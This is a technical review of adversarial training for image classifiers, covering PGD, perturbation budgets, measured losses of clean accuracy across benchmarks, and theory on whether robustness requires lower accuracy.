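# Adversarial training's cost in clean accuracy, and whether a non-adversarial loss can avoid it

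## Adversarial training and the claim against it

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to keep their answers unchanged when an input is altered in small, malicious ways. For each training image, an algorithm searches within a fixed limit for the alteration that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its current form, and *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a leading defence.

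Adversarially trained models usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard models do, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the four benchmarks that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench*. Some specialists consider this trade-off unavoidable. In a 2025 presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev said that no AI system can maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the trade-off as hard to manage. Since at least 2019, however, some researchers have claimed that a better loss function, computed only on unaltered images, makes a model robust without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images.

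### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f with many adjustable weights, written together as θ. Its input x is an image in the form of a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so x contains 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. For each class k the classifier computes a score z(k), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

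p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

where K is the number of classes. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how bad the output f(x) is when the true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when p(y) is 0.9 and 4.6 when p(y) is 0.01. It depends only on p(y), not on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. Several proposed replacements for cross-entropy are motivated by this omission.

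Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same computation, carried back to the image, gives the derivative with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers. This input gradient shows which small changes to the image raise the loss fastest. According to lecture notes from MIT, an attacker can therefore hold the weights fixed and optimise the input instead, looking for a small change δ that makes the loss large.

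When the search succeeds, x + δ is an adversarial example, an image that the model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single search step can be enough. Its fast gradient sign method adds ε to every input number whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every number whose gradient is negative. For a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also changed how GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, classified an image with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

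They explain this with a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 4.8, enough to shift the odds between two classes more than a hundredfold. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

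### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its value is meaningful only with a stated measure of change. Most papers use one of two measures.

The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute change to any single input number. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every colour value in the image at once, each up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, or about 3% of the range. Some papers, including *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), write this budget as ε = 8.

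The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker may use all of it on one colour value, moving that value by half its range, or spread it evenly, moving each value by only about 2.3/255. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, well over that limit. Robustness figures measured under the two budgets therefore cannot be compared directly. The four benchmarks in Bunzel's comparison use ℓ∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

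### The objective and one training step

Standard training looks for the weights that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: E[L(f(x), y)]

Here E is the average over images and their labels. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each image with the worst loss the attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x+δ), y)]

When ε = 0, the two objectives are the same. The second is attractive because a small value gives a guarantee against attacks. If the worst-case cross-entropy at an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

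The inner maximum is impractical to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss when an attacker uses it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One training step on a batch of images then goes as follows.

1. Choose a random starting change δ for each image, with every entry between −8/255 and 8/255.
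2. Run the network on x + δ, compute the loss, and carry the derivatives back to the image to obtain the input gradient.
3. Add 2/255 to each entry of δ where the gradient is positive and subtract 2/255 where it is negative.
4. Cut back any entry of δ that has left the permitted interval. This is the "projection". With an ℓ2 budget, the algorithm shrinks the whole of δ to length ε instead.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds.
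6. Compute the loss at the final x + δ and update the weights to lower it. The weights have stayed fixed until this point.

The last step may not lower the worst-case loss, since changing the weights can also change which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a direction of descent if the function is smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply, because real networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches reach similar losses, though it does not rule out a worse δ that such searches miss.

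Searching for adversarial examples to train on improves robustness far more than adding random noise does. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits using random noise of size ε, rather than a search, to alter the images. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for an undefended network and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. A method that omits the search therefore needs another way to achieve this robustness.

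### What the search costs in computing

Each step of PGD needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as a weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that K-step adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. On CIFAR-10, it reported 780 minutes for standard training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training, just under seven times as long. The largest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models have used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and hundreds of millions of synthetic images, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026).

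Shafahi and colleagues sped up adversarial training by reusing each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, which cut the time to 785 minutes. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, took a single gradient step from a random start, which requires about twice the computation of standard training per pass through the data. But when they started from zero instead, their network classified 85% of ordinary images correctly and none of the images that PGD had altered. Teymourian and colleagues describe the same collapse in other one-step methods. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rises sharply.

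The extra computing time can therefore be reduced, but the loss of accuracy is harder to reduce. The 785-minute network classified 85.96% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for the standard one. The "free" in that paper's title refers only to computing time.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the alternative

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed them within a stated limit. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was thus 7.9 points lower than that of a matched baseline, meaning a standard model with the same architecture,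 data and training effort. Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% robust accuracy for a standard network of similar design, which suggests that adversarial training greatly improved robustness.

Clean accuracy is the more reliable figure because it is a simple count, while robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, so researchers now favour a fixed battery of attacks called AutoAttack. They also watch for gradient masking, in which a vulnerable model scores well because its gradients don't guide the attack to inputs the model would misclassify.

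A non-adversarial loss is a training objective computed on unaltered inputs, without searching for harmful changes to them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early example, guided complement entropy, which replaces cross-entropy with a formula that also evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) offered a "drop-in replacement" for cross-entropy that widens the gap between the correct class and its closest competing classes. *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input, weighted by an estimate of how the training images are distributed.

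### Three claims in one phrase

Chen and colleagues promised "adversarial defense for free" and described their method as the first to improve robustness "without compromising performance". Li and colleagues used nearly the same terms. Such phrases can mean at least three different things.

- Claim A: the new loss gives substantial robustness, at the budgets in common use, with no fall from the clean accuracy of a matched baseline.
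- Claim B: the new loss costs less clean accuracy than adversarial training does at equal robust accuracy. Some cost may remain.
- Claim C: the new loss gives some robustness, against small changes, at no cost in clean accuracy.

A is the claim that would settle the dispute over lost clean accuracy. It entails C, because a model that withstands large changes also withstands the small ones among them. B concerns the robustness-accuracy frontier, the best clean accuracy a method reaches at each level of robust accuracy, and it could be true even if every robust model loses some clean accuracy. C is much the weakest claim and entails neither A nor B. Invented figures for four models with the same architecture and data show how much the three claims can differ.

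| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95% | 25% | 0% |
| New loss | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| Adversarial training, very small budget | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 87% | 82% | 48% |

C holds here, as the new loss raises robust accuracy at 1/255 from 25% to 60% while clean accuracy stays at 95%. A fails because an attacker still defeats the model on nearly every image at the usual budget of 8/255. B also fails, since adversarial training with a very small budget reaches the same robustness at the same clean accuracy. If a paper left out the third row, readers would see a new loss with eight points more clean accuracy than adversarial training. They might well conclude that B holds, even though one of the two remaining robust models is far more robust than the other.

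*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a result of this kind for a method that perturbs the network's weights during training, not the images. Clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%, and robust accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.4% under an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual 0.5. That supports C, and the gain is not trivial. A does not follow, because adversarial training with ℓ2 changes reached 57.5% robust accuracy in the same comparison, with 64.2% clean accuracy. B does not follow either, because it would need an adversarially trained model weak enough to match the 25.4%. Zhang and colleagues recommend their method as a substitute for adversarial training only where accuracy matters more than robustness.

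## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

Papers on adversarial training usually report a robust model's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the clean accuracy of a standard model with the same architecture. Without that baseline, if a robust model classifies 84% of ordinary images correctly, readers can't tell whether making it robust lowered its accuracy by two percentage points or ten. Bunzel built VanillaBench to supply the baseline for 186 robust models from RobustBench.

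RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers that lists each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, year and any extra training data. Huang, Chen and Lin explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop while classifying an image, because adaptive attacks often break them. They add that the competitive entries all use adversarial training, so the leaderboard roughly records that method's best results.

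### The average gap

Bunzel compared each robust model with several standard ones. He took the best and median standard accuracy on each dataset from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published results. For an architecture-matched comparison, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of a standard network of the same design, or of a related design if no figure had been published for the exact one. The robust models are less accurate in every case, and the gaps below are in percentage points.

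| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to exact architecture (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
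| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Among the 41 exact matches for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 to 15.8 points. On ImageNet, one model beat its baseline by 0.4 points, while another fell 20.5 points short.

The most robust models on the leaderboard are also among the most accurate. The ten with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points above the average for the whole group. A trade-off can still exist, because larger networks, more data and better training can raise both robust and clean accuracy. Measuring the cost therefore requires comparing a robust model with a similar standard one, which a plot of leaderboard entries doesn't do.

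### Why the choice of baseline changes the answer

The best standard model on CIFAR-10 reached 99.50% accuracy. Many robust models use WideResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep and ten times the usual width. Bunzel gives 96.00% for that network with standard training. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 with 90% clean accuracy would therefore be 9.5 points behind the best standard model but only 6 points behind the same network with standard training. The other 3.5 points come from the choice of network rather than adversarial training, though the full 9.5 may matter to someone deciding which model to deploy.

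On ImageNet, the standard results range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and using the median model instead of the best one cuts the average gap almost in half. Leaving out standard models that used extra data has much less effect. It does not change the best result on any dataset and lowers the median by at most about one point.

Comparing a robust model with a related architecture, as Bunzel does in 94 of 184 matches, introduces its own errors. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a network behind many strong robust models, and substituted the 95.34% that WideResNet-40-8 reaches on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10 scores higher than that despite being smaller than WideResNet-70-16, so the substitution probably understates the cost. The most robust model under the ℓ2 budget has 95.51% clean accuracy, which is 0.49 points below WideResNet-28-10 but 0.17 points above the substitute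 baseline, so the substitution makes a small loss look like a gain.

On CIFAR-100 the error seems to be larger and in the opposite direction. Bunzel places the most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline. This implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the robust model is 5.6 points below that. The 17.47-point average for CIFAR-100 is therefore almost certainly too high. The exact matches avoid this problem and give 13.96 points, though from only ten models.

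Even in the exact matches, the two networks may differ in training recipe or image preparation, because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from papers and model libraries instead of retraining the networks. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models under ℓ∞ used additional training data, which can hide part of the loss in clean accuracy. Some figure captions in VanillaBench also contradict its tables. In one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

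### Standard and adversarial training on the same network

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested three pairs of publicly available models on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. One pair uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image. The other two use Swin-B and Swin-L, transformers that divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

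| Network | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Cost in points | Robust accuracy at 4/255, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.35% | 63.99% | 12.36 | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | 84.84% | 76.86% | 7.98 | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 86.13% | 78.53% | 7.60 | 59.56% |

All three standard models scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. The newer networks lost less clean accuracy and gained more robustness, so the dataset alone does not determine the drop in clean accuracy. The two models in each pair come from different research groups, so their training recipes may differ. In their own Swin-B experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 84.19% with standard training and 77.20% with adversarial training, a drop of 7.0 points.

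Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained four ImageNet architectures with both standard and adversarial training and varied the training recipe. Standard training worked best with heavy data augmentation, which blends, recolours or partly erases training images, while adversarial training worked best with light augmentation.

| Network | Standard, heavy recipe | Standard, light recipe | Adversarial, light recipe | Cost against heavy recipe | Cost against light recipe |
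|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53% | 78.96% | 72.34% | 8.19 | 6.62 |
| DeiT-S | 74.61% | 73.38% | 66.80% | 7.81 | 6.58 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87% | 77.70% | 71.64% | 8.23 | 6.06 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84% | 75.74% | 66.16% | 10.68 | 9.58 |

Changing the standard model's training recipe, with the same architecture and data, thus changes the measured drop in clean accuracy by one to two points. If a paper reports that a new loss function preserves a point or two of clean accuracy, a weak baseline could account for the whole improvement.

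The recipe affects robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. An adversarially trained XCiT-S12 had 71.68% clean accuracy and 28.70% robust accuracy with the heavy recipe, and 72.34% and 41.78% with the light one. A loss of clean accuracy therefore means little without the corresponding robust accuracy.

### How the cost grows with the budget

The best-controlled evidence on how the budget affects clean accuracy comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). They trained the same networks from scratch at many budgets, always for 90 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet for standard training and for five ℓ∞ budgets.

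| Network | Standard | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 66.13% | 63.46% | 59.63% | 52.49% | 42.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.73% | 72.05% | 69.10% | 63.86% | 54.53% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 76.97% | 75.82% | 74.65% | 72.35% | 68.41% | 60.82% |

Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2.1 points at the smallest budget and 21.3 at the largest, and the drop grows by a factor of about 1.8 each time the budget doubles. Larger networks lose less at every budget. At 4/255, the drop is 17.3 points for ResNet-18, 11.9 for ResNet-50 and 8.6 for the wide network. But larger networks don't always lose less. Debenedetti and colleagues trained three sizes of XCiT and found drops of 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points from smallest to largest, although robust accuracy rose with size.

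Adversarial training barely changes clean accuracy when the perturbation budget is very small. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, Salman and colleagues measured 75.59% for ResNet-50, 0.2 points below standard training, and 77.17% for Wide ResNet-50-2, 0.2 points above it. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, that budget changes each colour value by about a thirtieth of one step on the 0–255 scale. *RobustART* (2021) found that mixing in adversarial training at 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. The transformers' gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the comparison did not use the heavily augmented recipe that suits them best.

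With a small enough budget, adversarial training therefore comes close to what Claim C promises for a new loss.

### Number of classes and difficulty of the task

In Bunzel's exact matches, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, at the same budget and image size. CIFAR-100's larger number of classes could explain the bigger drop, but so could its smaller number of training images per class. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, which is 500 per class for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

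*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) provides a partial check. It compares networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which has roughly the same number of images per class as the full dataset, with networks for all 1,000 classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the reductions in clean accuracy were as follows.

| Network | Cost with 1,000 classes | Cost with 100 classes |
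|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.97 | 9.12 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 10.08 | 11.28 |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.26 | 7.04 |
| VGG-16 | 16.88 | 16.06 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 classes increased the drop in clean accuracy by about two points on average, though for one network the drop got smaller. At a budget of 1, both Wide ResNet-50-2 and VGG-16 lost more accuracy with 100 classes than with 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the same number of passes through a smaller dataset means fewer weight updates. Still, it suggests that the number of classes alone explains little of the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

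Results on other datasets support this. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, Debenedetti and colleagues fine-tuned an XCiT-S12 already robustly trained on ImageNet. It lost only 2.77 points of clean accuracy at 8/255, while ResNet-50 lost 5.59. On a very easy task, there may be no visible drop. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports clean accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST of 99.48% for standard training and 99.46% for adversarial training. Keeping clean accuracy on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence that a new loss avoids the trade-off. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found the trade-off in medical data too, where the larger of two budgets again gave slightly lower accuracy.

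### Robust models from 2019 to 2026

Robust models have become more accurate on clean data. In Bunzel's data, their average clean accuracy rose from 86.99% for models from 2019 to 91.42% for those from 2024 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and from 62.56% to 77.35% on ImageNet. The gap between them and the best standard model fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points on CIFAR-10 and from 25.0 to 13.7 on ImageNet.

Much of the gain in robust models' clean accuracy on ImageNet came from better networks, which also helped standard models. From the ResNet-50 pair to the Swin-L pair that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested, clean accuracy rises by 14.5 points for the robust model and 9.8 for the standard one. The gap between the two therefore shrinks by 4.7 points, about a third of the robust model's gain.

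VanillaBench's newest entries date from 2024 and include the most robust model in each of the four settings. All of these models come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which makes a network's internal features sparser after adversarial training. Its CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues narrowed the gap further on CIFAR-10 by combining adversarial training with up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. They also trained the classifier to match some of the diffusion model's internal features. Their best transformer reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is about the same as the 95.2% Mądry and colleagues got from a standard network in 2017, but well below that of the best standard models today.

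With WideResNet-28-10, Huang and colleagues reached 93.17% clean accuracy, 2.8 points below Bunzel's 96.00% baseline for that architecture. However, the robust network was trained on 20 million synthetic images, while the baseline comes from a 2016 paper that used none. A standard network trained on the same images might exceed 96.00%, and the accuracy lost to adversarial training would then be larger. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture reached 69.85%, a gap of 10.9 points.

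Results on ImageNet have changed less. Huang and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B that reached 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy, about the same as the Swin-B model that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had tested two years earlier. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, still counted an adversarially trained Swin-L among the state of the art. It scored 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, close to the 78.80% and 62.12% of Bunzel's leading ImageNet model from 2024.

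## The view that robustness itself requires lower accuracy

Better networks and more data have reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but a gap remains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some researchers suspect that no method can close it. In their view, a standard classifier gets its last few points of accuracy from patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change to the image. A robust classifier must ignore those patterns, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary images, whatever loss function it was trained with.

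*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 standard ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about a third of that needed at 60%. This is only a correlation among undefended models that differ in many ways. The stronger case rests on a proof about an artificial dataset and on experiments with real images.

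### A dataset on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones.

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is an independent draw from N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

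Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label on about 99.9% of inputs.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 will subtract 0.06 from each weak feature when y = +1, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The averaging classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't flip the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right on 95% of inputs with or without an attack.

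Combining the strong and weak features doesn't help. The most accurate classifier possible on clean inputs treats the strong feature as 19-to-1 evidence and adds the evidence from the weak ones.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

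The conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. At ε = 0.003, the averaging classifier still has 99.7% robust accuracy, because the attacker can move the average by only a tenth of its distance from zero.

### Why every classifier faces the same limit

The table compares three classifiers, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for all of them. If a classifier's clean accuracy on this dataset is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

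δp / (1 − p)

for any budget ε of at least 2η. Here δ is the share of mistakes on clean inputs, not a change to an image. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the strong feature alone reaches.

The proof relies on two situations that no classifier can tell apart. Shifting the weak features of a +1 input by 2η gives them exactly the distribution they have for a −1 input. If the strong feature of an attacked +1 input is correct, the classifier therefore receives a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1. It receives the same thing from an unaltered −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. Answering +1 is right in the attacked case but wrong in the clean one. The attacked case makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the clean case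 only 5% of clean inputs, so each point of clean accuracy lost by answering +1 adds 19 points of robust accuracy.

To get the general bound, let a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs with a wrong strong feature and b its error rate on clean inputs with a correct one. Then

clean error = (1 − p)a + pb

robust accuracy ≤ pa + (1 − p)b

and, since p is at least one half, the second quantity is never more than p/(1 − p) times the first.

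This argument does not depend on the classifier's architecture, size or training. More data would not help either, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, on this dataset with a slightly larger η, a linear classifier that minimises an ordinary loss gets over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas one that minimises the adversarial version of the loss gets accuracy p on both. They concluded that adversarial training is necessary in this setting. But in one of their experiments, they used an ordinary loss to train a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, and it was more robust than an adversarially trained one. Robustness is therefore possible without searching for attacks, at least for simple models.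 This is consistent with their trade-off theorem, which rules out only robustness without a loss of accuracy.

### Predictive but fragile features in real images

The artificial dataset would matter little if photographs contained nothing like its weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

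E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the attacker has reduced it as far as the budget allows:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

where δ is again a change to the image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the artificial dataset, the average of the weak features is non-robust at ε = 0.06, and the strong feature is robust.

To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a target class at random, altered the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make a standard network predict that class, and relabelled it to match. An image labelled "ship" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

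The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a stricter experiment, every target was the next class in the list, so the visible content of each image consistently pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes. When the alterations were made with an adversarially trained network instead, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with next-class targets. The small alterations that fool a standard network therefore contain patterns that help to identify classes.

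Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it over 1,000 steps so that an adversarially trained network's internal features for it resembled those for the original. They gave each rebuilt image the original's label and trained a new network on these images without adversarial search. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network's features.

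| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on specially prepared images gave a network substantial robustness, which held up against attacks of up to 2,500 steps. But the method still required adversarial search, because the images were prepared using an adversarially trained network.

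The network trained on robust features is 9.9 points less accurate on clean images than the standard network, but the control is also 7.6 points less accurate. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from rebuilding the images, leaving about 2.3 points that the missing non-robust features could explain. This weakens the evidence that robustness itself requires lower accuracy.

The argument is also incomplete, because robustness requires lower accuracy only if no set of robust features can reach the same accuracy, and the experiments show only that non-robust features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe similar datasets on which standard training learns a fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists and adversarial training finds it.

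*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the same experiments differently. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, which causes some interference between the features. An attacker can slightly activate many interfering features to produce a large false signal. On this account, the new network learned something useful from the mislabelled images because the alterations activated combinations of useful features. Robustness would then reduce accuracy because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features, and a large enough network might avoid this loss.

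The evidence comes mainly from toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units. In these networks, more superposition made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, the only evidence is that robust versions have internal features that are easier to separate, an indirect sign of less superposition. The experiments do not establish how much of the accuracy loss in large image classifiers comes from reduced superposition.

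### Theory from 2026

Recent proofs extend the conflict between robustness and accuracy beyond the 2018 dataset. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. The model receives labelled examples of a new two-class task and classifies another input without changing its weights. In every task, the inputs of each class are normally distributed around the class mean, and the two means lie on opposite sides of zero.

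Kumano proved that an adversarially trained model of this kind has a clean error above the lowest possible by a fixed amount, even with infinitely many training tasks and examples. The theorem assumes that

- the ℓ2 budget is greater than zero but smaller than the distance from zero to a class mean;
- the network has enough layers for the complexity of the data;
- the loss is smooth, convex and decreasing, as the logistic loss is;
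- the directions that help to separate the classes have at least two different variances.

If those directions all have the same variance, there is no loss of clean accuracy.

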